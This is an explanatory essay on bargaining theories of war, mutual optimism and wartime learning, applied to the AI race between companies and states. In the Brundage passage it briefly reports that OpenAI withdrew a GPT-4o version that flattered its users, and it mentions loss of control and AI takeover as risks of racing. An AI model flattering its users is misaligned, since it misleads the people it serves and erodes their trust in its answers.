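# Whether fighting and racing reveal relative strength and correct rivals' optimism

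## Why rivals who overrate themselves fight or race instead of dividing the prize

Two rivals who want the same thing can fight for it or divide it. Political scientists who study war as bargaining start from the fact that war destroys lives and money that both sides could have kept. Whatever result a war produces, both would have done better to agree on that result beforehand. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that in widely used textbooks this approach has displaced the older one, in which states fight because they value victory more than what they lose by fighting. Unlike the older approach, the bargaining approach has to explain why rivals miss a deal that would leave both better off. One answer is that each side overrates its own chances. If so, battles or the successive rounds of a technology race might correct the error by showing rivals who is stronger, which could make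 a deal possible.

### The settlement range

The standard statement of the puzzle comes from the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) imagines two people bargaining over $100. If they fail to agree, each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them, an expected $50 minus the $20. Neither will accept less than that, and any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight. The set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting is called the settlement range.

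The same reasoning works for any balance of strength. Set the prize at 1, let p be the chance that side A wins, and measure each side's losses from fighting, whoever wins, as a fraction of the prize. A expects p minus its losses from a war, and will accept any share above that. B will let A have any share up to p plus B's losses. These two limits differ by the sum of both sides' losses, whatever p is. A stronger A gets a better deal, but there is still a range of deals that both sides prefer to war, so neither a lopsided nor an even balance is a reason to fight.

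To get this result, Fearon assumed that both sides know that some true probability of victory exists, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided. He thought the prize is rarely indivisible in practice, because states can link one dispute to another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska.

### Blainey's thesis and the arithmetic of optimism

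The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973), a study of international wars since 1700, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." According to a 1973 Kirkus review, he described war as "a dispute about measurements" and argued that peace comes when the combatants roughly agree on how strong each of them is. Blainey found unjustified optimism just before most wars, and Lehmann's review of the fourth edition (2025), *The Paradoxes of War*, gives Vladimir Putin's expectation of a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 as a classic case.

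Two rivals are usually called mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. For example, two rivals, A and B, want a prize worth 1, and each loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.65, A expects 0.6 from a fight and B expects 0.55. Neither will settle for less than it expects from fighting, so together they demand 1.15, and no division of the prize can satisfy both.

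In general, no deal exists when the two beliefs add up to more than 1 plus the joint costs. Here the beliefs add up to 1.35 and the limit is 1.2. If the rivals had put their chances at 0.6 and 0.55, they would still have been too optimistic between them, but their demands would have added up to 0.95, leaving a little to share. The higher the joint costs, the more the rivals can overrate themselves and still settle. They can also fail to settle when one of them expects to lose. If one rival gives itself only a 40% chance and the other is 90% sure of winning, their beliefs add up to 1.3, which is still above the limit.

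The Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904, fits this pattern well. Fearon notes that Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance of victory if Japan attacked at once. These probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, so both sides would have preferred some settlement to war only if their combined costs of fighting had reached about half the value of what they were fighting over.

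### Why rivals who could compare notes do not

Blainey attributed optimism largely to mood, such as nationalism, crowd psychology and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon accepted that such things happen but asked whether fully rational leaders could also disagree. Under the common prior assumption, which he took from the economist John Harsanyi, rivals with the same information would hold the same beliefs. Rational disagreement must then come from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or its likely losses from fighting and the other does not. Private information alone does not explain war, because two sides that dread those losses could pool what they know, arrive at one estimate and find a deal unless something stopped them.

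Fearon's answer was that rivals have an incentive to misrepresent their strength. A side that looks stronger gets better terms, so both weak and strong sides will claim to be strong, and their claims aren't credible. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, compared the situation to poker. If each player was dealt the same hand every round and everyone knew the hands, the sure losers would stop betting and there would be no game. Likewise, rivals account for anything both can see, such as the size of an army, in the terms of a settlement, so only what remains hidden can cause a fight.

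*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar 2011) models this mechanism, and its terms can reproduce the beliefs in the example above. B makes A a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. B thinks there is a one-in-eight chance that A is strong and would win 70% of the time, and a seven-in-eight chance that A is weak and would win 30% of the time, so on average B gives itself a 65% chance of victory. A knows that it is strong.

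B can guarantee peace by offering 0.6, which even a strong A will take, and keep 0.4, or it can offer 0.2, which only a weak A will take. The low offer gives B 0.8 seven times in eight and a losing war, worth 0.2, the eighth time, for an average of 0.725. B therefore makes the low offer, A, which is in fact strong, refuses, and they fight. If B had known that A was strong, both sides would have preferred any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war. A cannot convince B by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get 0.6 instead of 0.2. With these numbers, B makes the higher offer only if it thinks the chance of facing a strong rival is above two in three.

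In July 1914, as Fearon recounts, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Japan had a different problem in 1904. Its leaders knew the quality of their reformed army and had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had simply announced these advantages.

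Fearon qualified Blainey's thesis by pointing out that rivals can agree entirely about who would win and still fight, if one of them misjudges how much the other minds the costs of war. In the lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, an outside observer would put the chance of war at 21% when only one side's costs are hidden, and at 34% when that side's estimate of its own strength is hidden too. The calculation treats every possible value as equally likely, so the increase is more reliable than the exact figures.

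Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot explain war between rational states at all. A reveals that it is strong by refusing the low offer. B would then like to offer more, and on their account only the rules of the model prevent it. Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay's own models let one side impose peace on an opponent who prefers war, which no real state can do. This reply is good, but the objection still has some force against any model that stops after one offer, since a refusal is itself evidence of strength.

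Leaders are also less than fully rational, which Lake and Wan name as the main challenge to the bargaining theory. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman tested almost 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. They were especially prone to believing false statements. Friedman connects this to mutual optimism, because officials on each side who ask whether their own side will win will lean towards yes. The officials were answering quick survey questions rather than planning campaigns, and two minutes of training improved their judgement significantly. Still, private information is clearly not the only source of inflated estimates.

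It is harder to measure how much optimism matters in practice, because governments seldom record how likely they think they are to win. Bas and Schub studied this using secret alliances, which give one side a reason for confidence that the other cannot see. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, they found that mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%. Increasing the sum of the two sides' expected chances of winning from 0.8 to 1.3 raised the likelihood from 2.6% to 3.1%. These effects are modest, although the method may understate them because it misses alliances that are still secret.

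### When caution is not enough

Aversion to risk also favours a deal, as the damage and expense of fighting do. Most people would rather have half of something for certain than toss a coin for all of it. Fearon showed that if both rivals feel this way and agree on the odds, a settlement range exists even when fighting involves no damage or expense. Optimism can eliminate this range too.

Cautious rivals can settle despite some optimism, even without counting the costs of fighting or racing. Suppose each side values a share of the prize at its square root. Half the prize is then worth about 0.71, while an even chance at all of it is worth only 0.5. A chance p of winning everything is worth p, so a rival will accept a sure share of p squared or more. Two rivals who both see the odds as even need only a quarter of the prize each. If each puts its chances at 0.7, they need 0.49 each, or 0.98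 in all, and can just settle. At 0.75 they need 0.5625 each, or 1.125 in all, which is more than the whole prize, so they can't settle. The limit is a little below 0.71. For more cautious rivals, who valued shares at the fourth root, it would be about 0.84.

The technologist Eric Drexler argued in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that if AI multiplies the world's resources a thousandfold, the difference between a half share and a 90% share will look small beside the gain from either. He uses a logarithmic scale, on which each tenfold increase counts the same. If two rivals start with equal holdings, an equal split multiplies each side's holdings by 1,000, which is three tenfold steps. Winning a race and capturing all the growth multiplies them by almost 2,000, or 3.3 steps. Assuming the loser merely keeps what it has, a rival would have to rate its chances of winning above 91% to prefer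 the race. Few rivals should be that confident, but two who were each 95% sure of winning would still refuse to share.

### From war to AI competition

The rivals in AI are the companies building the most capable systems and the states behind them, chiefly the United States and China. Racing costs them money and leaves safety work undone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that racing makes war more likely and could cause humans to lose control of the technology altogether. The rivals could instead settle by dividing the gains, limiting what either side builds, or slowing down together. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, proposes a settlement between the United States and China based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

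Competition over AI favours mutual optimism. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may expect to win. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to AI, noting that satellites can reveal the size of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms run inside or how good its unreleased models are. Drexler stresses in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) that even experts disagree about what current systems can do.

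A decisive outcome, in war or in AI, is a victory or lead that the other side can no longer contest. For AI, the usual candidate is superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. It might let its owner outgrow or disarm everyone else, though this is disputed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance above 50% if one country alone develops it. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether such technology would overturn the nuclear balance at all, and in it Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker.

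The analogy between war and the AI race is loose in several places. Rivals give up peace when they start a war, but AI companies are already racing. They also sell what they develop along the way, which offsets part of the cost of racing. And there are more than two of them. If three companies each claim an even chance of winning, their claimed chances add up to 150%, so as a group they are already badly overconfident.

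Outsiders also suffer much of the damage. Katja Grace, writing in Time in 2023, compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints, believing he can do it more carefully than his neighbour. If two rivals feel only half of the damage of 0.1 each, they will fail to reach a deal when their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1.1, rather than the 1.2 it would take if they felt all of it. And if everyone can lose, the true chances of winning add up to less than 1, so even estimates that add up to exactly 1 are too high.

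Finally, some defeats are worse than others, and this affects how tempting it is to race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an AI race in which losing to a rival state is as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover. The paper concedes that this is unrealistic, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that a more realistic ranking would make racing somewhat more tempting.

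There are four views of what happens once such rivals start fighting or racing. The most hopeful is that fighting and racing correct optimism, because the results bring the rivals' estimates of their strength closer together, until their demands no longer add up to more than the prize. Sceptics reply that rivals learn slowly from fighting, since results are often ambiguous and each side can interpret them in its own favour. A third view is that knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous, because it can lead competitors to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. The fourth is that distrust prevents a deal even between rivals who agree about their strength, because the side that will be stronger later cannot commit now to a fair division.

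## The view that fighting and racing correct optimism

The hopeful view starts from the fact that nearly all wars end because the two governments agree to stop, while both could still fight on. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, took this to mean that fighting is part of the bargaining rather than an alternative to it. A theory of war then has to explain why states need to fight before they can agree, and models in which bargaining ends when fighting begins cannot explain this.

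Wagner's own explanation drew on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that commanders could use an operation to change what the enemy expected from the rest of the war, even if it didn't bring the enemy closer to defeat. Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, quotes Wagner as comparing limited fighting to "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about a war fought to the finish. Battles can test a side's claim to be strong because a weak side can't keep winning them as a strong side would.

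### Learning battle by battle

Suppose that A and B fight a series of battles, and that A's chance of winning each one is either 0.6 or 0.4. A is 90% sure that it is 0.6, and B is 90% sure that it is 0.4. If the war is long enough that the side with the better odds in each battle is almost certain to win the war, each side gives itself about a 90% chance of victory, and the two estimates add up to about 180%.

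Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its chance of winning each battle is 0.6 rather than 0.4. It would lose 40% of its battles in the first case and 60% in the second, so each defeat multiplies these odds by two thirds. Each victory multiplies them by one and a half, which undoes a defeat, so the change in the odds depends only on A's net defeats (its defeats minus its victories). B starts with odds of 1 to 9 and revises them in the same way.

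The table tracks the two sides, assuming that B is right and A's true chance of winning a battle is 0.4. On average, A then wins two of every five battles and loses three.

| Net defeats for A | Battles needed, on average | A's belief that A is stronger | B's belief that A is stronger | Sum of each side's own chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 180% |
| 3 | 15 | 73% | 3% | 170% |
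| 6 | 30 | 44% | 1% | 143% |
| 9 | 45 | 19% | 0.3% | 119% |
| 10 | 50 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 113% |

If each side would still lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting to the end, they can settle once their estimates add up to less than 120%. This happens at A's ninth net defeat, after about 45 battles. Theorists call this narrowing of the gap between rivals' estimates convergence. Nearly all of the change is in A's estimate, because B's was right from the start. But there is about a one in forty chance that luck will put A nine victories ahead before it is ever nine behind. B will then give way, and they will settle as though A were the stronger side.

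Learning is slow in this example because 0.6 and 0.4 are close together. If the two possibilities were 0.8 and 0.2, each defeat would cut A's odds of being the stronger side to a quarter of their previous value. Three net defeats, which would take only five battles on average, would lower A's confidence that it was stronger to 12%. Fighting therefore corrects optimism faster when the sides are more unequal. A war can also end before the optimism is corrected. In the original example, if five net defeats were enough to make A collapse, it would collapse while still 54% sure that it was the stronger side.

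Rivals learn even less from a stalemate. If both sides think A's chance of winning each battle must be either 0.6 or 0.4, an even record won't change their beliefs, however many battles they fight. They can learn from a stalemate only if they already thought they might be evenly matched. Even then, they may learn slowly. If A starts out 80% sure of 0.6 and gives 0.5 and 0.4 a 10% chance each, then after each side has won fifty of a hundred battles, A will put 46% on 0.5 but still 48% on 0.6.

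### Rivals who agree to disagree

A and B in this example know that they disagree, but neither treats the other's confidence as evidence. Under the common prior assumption, each would do so. If both had started with even odds and each had then received private evidence favouring itself by nine to one, each would conclude that the other's evidence cancelled out its own and return to even odds.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, drop the common prior, so their two nations start with different beliefs about who would prevail. The war moves back and forth as a random walk, one step for each battle, and the two sides learn only from battlefield results. Smith and Stam find that later disputes are less likely to lead to armed conflict after a long war than after a short one. The longer the previous war and the greater its losses, the shorter the fighting is likely to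 be if a later dispute does turn violent.

The table suggests why. Rivals who fight until the ninth net defeat enter their next dispute with beliefs that leave room for a deal. If an outside power had imposed a ceasefire after the third, they would enter it with estimates that still added up to 170%. This holds only while their relative strength stays the same, so if one side rearms during a long peace, what they learned from the war could become out of date.

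Fey and Ramsay objected in 2006 to the way beliefs diverge in this model. Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that the different starting beliefs were fundamental to it. By Fearon's strict standard, rational rivals should not disagree in this way, but the assumption reasonably describes governments that have heard each other's boasts for years and discounted them. However, the model does not explain where the disagreement came from, and the two sides in it have nothing to learn from each other's offers.

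### Learning from offers and refusals

Other theorists kept the common prior but gave one side private information. The uninformed side can then learn its rival's strength by seeing which offers the rival accepts and rejects, a process economists call screening. Filson and Werner built such a model in 2002. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) describes it as one in which each battle uses up some of the two sides' limited resources and only the uninformed side makes offers. War can begin because that side underestimates a defender, who then fights to show that it need not concede so much.

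Filson and Werner solved only a special case in which resources run out after two battles. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), they later used computation to study more complex settings and examine when wars last.

In Slantchev's model, two sides, A and B, take turns proposing how to divide a stream of benefits. If B accepts A's proposal, the war ends. If B refuses, they fight a battle, and then B proposes. Each battle is for one of a fixed number of military objectives, such as forts. The military position is the number of objectives A holds, which rises by one when A wins a battle and falls by one when A loses. A side that holds all the objectives takes all the benefits. Every round of fighting harms both sides, and both would rather have benefits now than later.

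Position is separate from strength. In Slantchev's example, Germany gained the Sudetenland and its fortifications from Czechoslovakia in 1938. This brought Germany closer to total victory over the Czechs even if its chance of winning any single battle had not changed.

If both sides know A's chance of winning a battle, B accepts A's first offer and they never fight. Fighting starts only when B knows the chance and A does not. In Slantchev's model, B can be weak, moderately strong or strong.

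In his original solution, A opens with an offer that only a weak B will take. If B refuses, they fight. A moderately strong B then makes an offer that A can accept, while a strong B deliberately asks for too much and they fight again. A then knows that B is strong, and offers it terms to match. A weak B could pretend to be strong by refusing too, but it would have to fight a battle it would probably lose, and then bargain from a worse position.

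Slantchev concludes that the two sides learn more from offers and refusals than from battles. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2006), a correction to the article, gives an example of how large the difference can be. Side A thinks there is a 60% chance that side B is weak, a 36% chance that it is moderately strong and a 4% chance that it is strong. A would win 95% of its battles against a weak B, 75% against a moderately strong one and 15% against a strong one.

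If B refuses A's opening offer, A can rule out a weak B. If A had instead lost a battle without making an offer, it would still put the chance of a weak B at 19%, and a victory would have raised that chance to 67%. No run of battles could bring it to zero. B's answer to the offer gives A 0.97 bits of information on average, where one bit is the information from a fair coin toss. A battle gives 0.13 bits on average, so A learns about seven times as much from the answer. However, a lost battle is better evidence than a refusal that B is strong, because it raises the chance of a strong B from 4% to 22%, while a refusal raises it only to 10%.

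Slantchev therefore thought that Wagner had overrated the battlefield, where confusion lets observers reach very different verdicts on the same engagement. The two disagree less than this suggests, since A can trust B's refusal only because B must then fight a battle. If B could refuse without having to fight, it would refuse even when weak, and A would have no more reason to believe the refusal than the boasts that Fearon said nobody should believe.

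### What the correction changed

The error in the 2003 proof concerned B's counteroffer. Slantchev assumed that A, after receiving an offer it could accept, would still be unsure whether B was moderately strong or strong. But in his solution only a moderately strong B would make such an offer. A should therefore conclude that B is moderately strong and hold out for more, and a patient B will anticipate this.

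Another of Slantchev's examples shows how much B can lose by revealing its strength. A holds six of the ten objectives. It has already ruled out that B is weak and is 90% sure that B is moderately strong. If a moderately strong B makes an offer that A will accept, B gets 0.26 of the prize. If B instead demands the whole prize, fights a battle and waits for A's next offer, it can expect 0.56, even after subtracting the cost of the battle. So it makes the same impossible demand as a strong B would, and A learns nothing from it.

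B's behavior now depends on its patience. A very patient B asks for too much whatever its strength. If B is somewhat less patient, only the stronger types ask for too much, as in the original solution. A very impatient B makes an acceptable offer whatever its strength. When B is very patient, the war lasts one battle longer than in the original solution. A fights a moderately strong B twice instead of once before they settle, and a strong B three times instead of twice.

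Slantchev maintained that all of his substantive conclusions still held, including the one about offers and battles. He was right about refusals, since A still learns B's strength from B's answers to A's offers. But his model differed from its predecessors mainly in allowing B to make counteroffers, and when B is patient, A now learns nothing from them. In those rounds A can learn only from the battle. Winning lowers A's estimate of the probability that B is strong from 10% to 2%, and losing raises it to 27%.

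### Why a war can end before anyone expects defeat

Slantchev's main conclusion, which he calls the Principle of Convergence, is that fighting stops being useful once the rivals have nothing more to learn from it. They can settle when they agree on how likely each outcome is. Two rivals who both put A's chance of winning at 55% can make peace at once, although either could still win. Earlier writers had thought that a ceasefire required a clear military trend showing both sides who was going to win, which is a much harder condition to meet.

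A can stop testing B before it knows exactly how strong B is. In the ten-objective example, A stops once it thinks the chance that B is strong is above 30%. At that point, the possible gain from another low offer is no longer worth the risk of another battle, so A offers the terms that a strong B would accept.

Rivals can go to war without expecting to win. In the example, the moderately strong B would win only a quarter of its battles, and A already holds six of the ten objectives, so B's chance of winning the war outright is about one in 700. B still fights to get better terms, because A cannot rule out that B is strong, and because defeating B would take about eight more battles on average.

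This is a serious challenge to Blainey. A puts its own chance of winning at about 90% and B puts its own at close to zero, so their estimates add up to less than 100% and there is no mutual optimism. Slantchev called the old puzzle of how both sides could expect victory irrelevant. That claim is too strong, because a model in which wars can start without mutual optimism doesn't show that actual wars start that way. The model does show that fighting can correct other mistakes. In the example, A mistakenly thinks that B might be strong, and B benefits from being overrated.

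In Slantchev's model, the war tends to last longer when B's possible strengths differ more widely, because a strong B has more to gain from proving its strength and A has more to gain from finding out. Patient rivals also fight longer because they hold out for better terms, although theorists usually expect rivals who care about the future to cooperate more. An older school of thought held that fighting made agreement harder because success on the battlefield leads a side to demand more. Slantchev finds that success does raise a side's demands, but that A also learns from the war what B will accept.

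Even so, the rivals in Slantchev's worked examples learn what they need in two or three battles, which makes it hard to explain wars that last for years. Later models by Powell and Fearon address that problem.

### A faster and more open race

In a technology race, each round of results could serve as a battle. A good result brings a competitor closer to a decisive outcome and is also evidence of who is better at the work. The arithmetic of the battle example still applies, so a contest with too few rounds can end before the trailing competitor accepts that it is behind. Screening applies less easily. If rivals never propose terms to each other, they have no refusals to learn from, only results.

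The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2025 volume from Perry World House and RAND. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan for itself across many fields. She thinks the main danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have built, what they intend or what they would not tolerate.

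Kreps builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, and some may decide to strike before a rival grows stronger. She sees this dilemma in the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AI to make the problem worse because rivals can see little of each other's progress.

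A faster race would shorten this period, and a more transparent one would let rivals revise their expectations along the way. Kreps assumes only moderate transparency, in which companies would publish evaluations, disclose something about their models and let others estimate how much computing power they use, but could keep their designs and training data secret. She also hopes that AGI would steady relations, since governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. They could not learn this from racing, because they would need to have AGI already. She accepts that governments that trusted such simulations too much could end up sharing the simulations' errors.

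Running the same race faster would let the rivals learn sooner, but they would learn no more by the end, because the number of rounds is the same. Transparency can make each round better evidence, much as rivals learn more from a battle when a side's chance of winning is either 0.8 or 0.2 than when it is either 0.6 or 0.4.

The argument for a faster race is that it shortens the period in which uncertainty about relative strength could lead to war. If each year of uncertainty carried a 2% risk of war, the total risk would be about 33% over twenty years and about 10% over five. But if racing faster raised the yearly risk to about 8%, the five-year race would be about as dangerous as the twenty-year one.

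Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that hurrying does make AI development more dangerous. His best evidence is that companies cut corners. He writes that two years earlier some had held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. He grants that better testing methods explain some of this change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release, and he cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

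These examples show haste in commercial products, and applying them to war takes further argument. Brundage argues that rivals need time to learn how to live with a new technology. The nuclear powers reached a fairly stable balance only after years of diplomacy and contact between their armed forces, and they set up hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. He thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to attack at once, on incomplete information. Automated forces might also escalate a clash before any human understood what was happening.

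Kreps and Brundage also expected very different timelines. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress up to late 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, there is less to gain by shortening it further.

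They agree that rivals should be able to see more of what the others are doing. Brundage proposes that auditors track how companies and states use their advanced chips, so that rivals could get evidence without having to race for it. He warns that counting chips is not enough, because better algorithms get more out of each chip.

Kreps recognises that a state that discloses its progress while its rival does not may lose ground, and she expects authoritarian states to be more reluctant to disclose than democracies. In Slantchev's model, reluctance depends on strength. Uncertainty hurts strong states most, so they have reason to reveal their strength, while weak and moderately strong states benefit from it and will resist transparency. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, the editors ask whether competitive pressure also makes transparency less likely. If it does, the faster race that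 Kreps wants would give rivals less information about each other.

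## The view that fighting teaches slowly

The hopeful view assumes that rivals start a war or a race without knowing who is stronger, and that they learn this from the results within a reasonable time. Some sceptics argue that rational rivals would correct their optimism before the first battle, so optimism that lasts into the fighting probably has causes that battles do not easily remove. Others accept that rivals start out ignorant but find that learning can stall for years, and that the prospect of learning can itself delay a deal.

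### What readiness to fight already reveals

Fey and Ramsay (2007) introduce their argument in *Mutual Optimism and War* with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1, the other loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything. A roll of 4 looks good enough to play, since it beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two. But Bob can work this out too, and he will play only with a 4 or better. Alice's 4 can then at best tie, so she should decline, and so should Bob when he rolls a 4. Once both decline with a 4, a 5 can at best tie, so they should decline with that too. That leaves only a pair of sixes, which would tie and cost both players the fee, so they never play, whatever they roll.

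The theorem replaces the players with two states that share a common prior. Both know when a war is about to start. It starts only if both stand firm, and either can instead choose a settlement whose terms may reflect the true balance of strength but do not depend on who asked for it. On average across all the situations in which the two would fight, each side's chance of winning must exceed its share of the settlement by at least its costs, or it would rather settle. But the two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares, so this cannot be true of both sides, and there are no situations in which they would fight. Fey and Ramsay imagine two states on the brink of war with a hotline between them, and argue that at least one will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept.

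If they are right, little optimism remains for battles to correct, because each side has already learned what it needed to know from the other's readiness to fight.

Slantchev and Tarar accept the mathematics but think it describes the wrong situation. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute a prize worth 1. Each expects to win 0.5 by fighting, minus 0.25 in losses from the war, so fighting is worth 0.25 to each. The settlement on offer gives the first state 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's rules it can't, because the first can prevent war by choosing the settlement. Neither state is uncertain about anything, so the peace results from the model's rules.

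Slantchev and Tarar also explain why readiness to fight is weaker evidence than readiness to play dice. A player with a low roll gains nothing by pretending to want a game, so anyone who offers to play probably has a high roll. In a crisis, a weak state may also act ready to fight, hoping that its rival will make concessions rather than go to war. Like a refusal in Slantchev's model, this signal is informative only if it carries a real risk of war.

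Even a credible refusal can leave a lot of doubt. In an example adapted from theirs, A would win a war 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, depending on whether it is strong, moderately strong or weak, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A is strong and a one-in-three chance that it is moderately strong. B's best opening offer is one that only a weak A would accept. A is strong, so it refuses.

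The two sides' estimates of their own chances now add up to 114%, down from 129%. This is below the limit of 120%, so there are divisions that both would prefer to war. But although B has learned something from the refusal, it would still risk war if it could use the hotline at this point, by offering only enough to satisfy a moderately strong A. That offer is worth 0.41 to B on average, while one that even a strong A would accept leaves B with 0.35.

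Fey and Ramsay returned to the question in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), arguing that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war when either side can choose to fight. Slantchev's model of wartime bargaining, in which a defender with almost no hope of victory fights for better terms, supports the claim that it isn't necessary. On the original question, Slantchev and Tarar have the better case. A side's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength and should reduce a rational rival's optimism, but it need not eliminate that optimism when bluffing is advantageous.

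Optimism is harder to correct if it is a bias. Fey and Ramsay's theorem still rules out war under some lapses in reasoning, such as a leader who never infers anything from the absence of a warning, and under some differences in the rivals' starting beliefs. Other differences in starting beliefs make war possible. They also prove that flawed reasoning about information can have the same effect as different starting beliefs. A leader who is sure that he is stronger, and that his opponent cannot see it, learns nothing from her readiness to fight because he expected it. He may even want a war to show her that she is wrong.

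Such leaders can learn only from battles, and a biased leader may misread those too. In the earlier example, A is 90% sure that it is the stronger side but wins only two battles in five, and the two sides can settle after about 45 battles. If A counts every victory but blames one defeat in six on bad luck, it counts four victories and five defeats in ten battles. Its estimate falls half as fast, and a settlement takes about 90 battles. If it explains away half of its defeats, it counts four victories and three defeats, so it grows more confident even though it is losing most of its battles.

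### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Rational rivals can learn from offers as well as battles, and offers take much less time. A government that can make a new offer every day should quickly find out what its opponent will accept, so it is puzzling that many wars last for years.

The political scientist Robert Powell modeled this in 2004. According to Fearon and Jin (2021) in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, his result depends on what one side does not know about the other. If it is unsure only about its rival's costs, being able to make more offers before the first battle reduces fighting, and in the limit eliminates it. If it is unsure about its rival's strength, the two may have to fight at least one battle, and it learns from both offers and battle results.

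A rival's strength affects what both sides can expect from a war. Suppose that a government and a rebel group are fighting over revenue worth 1 a year. Tough rebels will stop fighting for a share of 0.6, and soft ones for 0.3. If the soft rebels fight just as well as the tough ones but suffer more from it, the government expects the same from a war with either, say 0.3. Paying 0.6 leaves it with 0.4, which is more than it expects from fighting, even if the rebels are soft.

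The government would still prefer to concede 0.3. But soft rebels refuse that offer because they know that refusing will soon bring a better one, since the government gains from a quick settlement at anything up to 0.7. The government soon offers 0.6. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist free to cut its price at any moment cannot persuade customers to pay a high price today.

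In the other version, the tough rebels are better at fighting, and the government expects 0.3 from a war against them but 0.6 from a war against weak rebels. Paying 0.6 leaves it with 0.4, which is better than fighting tough rebels and worse than fighting weak ones. If it had to choose between paying and fighting to the finish, it would pay only if it thought the chance of facing weak rebels was below one in three. A more confident government has little reason to raise its offer quickly.

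Fearon and Jin show that even slight uncertainty about strength can make a war much longer. In one of their examples, only the rebels' costs are hidden, and the government makes one offer a month. A war that breaks out lasts two months on average and never more than three. With daily offers, it ends within three days. They then add slight uncertainty about strength: if the war ends in a military victory, strong rebels win 51% of the time and weak ones 49%. With monthly offers, the average war now lasts over four months and the longest lasts nine. With daily offers, the longest still lasts about six and a half months.

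Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* studies crisis bargaining in general, without assuming a particular sequence of offers. It finds that uncertainty about a rival's costs may be fairly harmless, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. This is a difficulty for the hopeful view, because relative strength is what battles are supposed to reveal.

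### When an accepted offer is bad news

When strength is hidden, accepting an offer can reveal weakness, just as a used-car seller who readily accepts a price may reveal that the car is poor. In the example above, strong rebels refuse any offer between 0.4 and 0.6, but weak rebels may accept one. If they accept, the government learns that it has conceded more than it would have lost by fighting them. Fearon and Jin call this ex post regret.

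A government that wants to end a war with rebels who may be strong still has to raise its offer through this range to reach 0.6. If weak rebels were likely to accept offers in this range, the government would do better to raise its offers more slowly. So in the model's solution, weak rebels almost always refuse these offers. Because strong rebels refuse them too, the government keeps making offers but learns almost nothing from each refusal.

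This makes the chance of a settlement U-shaped over time. In one of Fearon and Jin's simulations, weak rebels accept the first monthly offer about 90% of the time and the second about 80% of the time. They hardly ever accept after that until about four and a half years in, when the government makes an offer that even strong rebels will take. The war is much more likely to end in a military victory before then.

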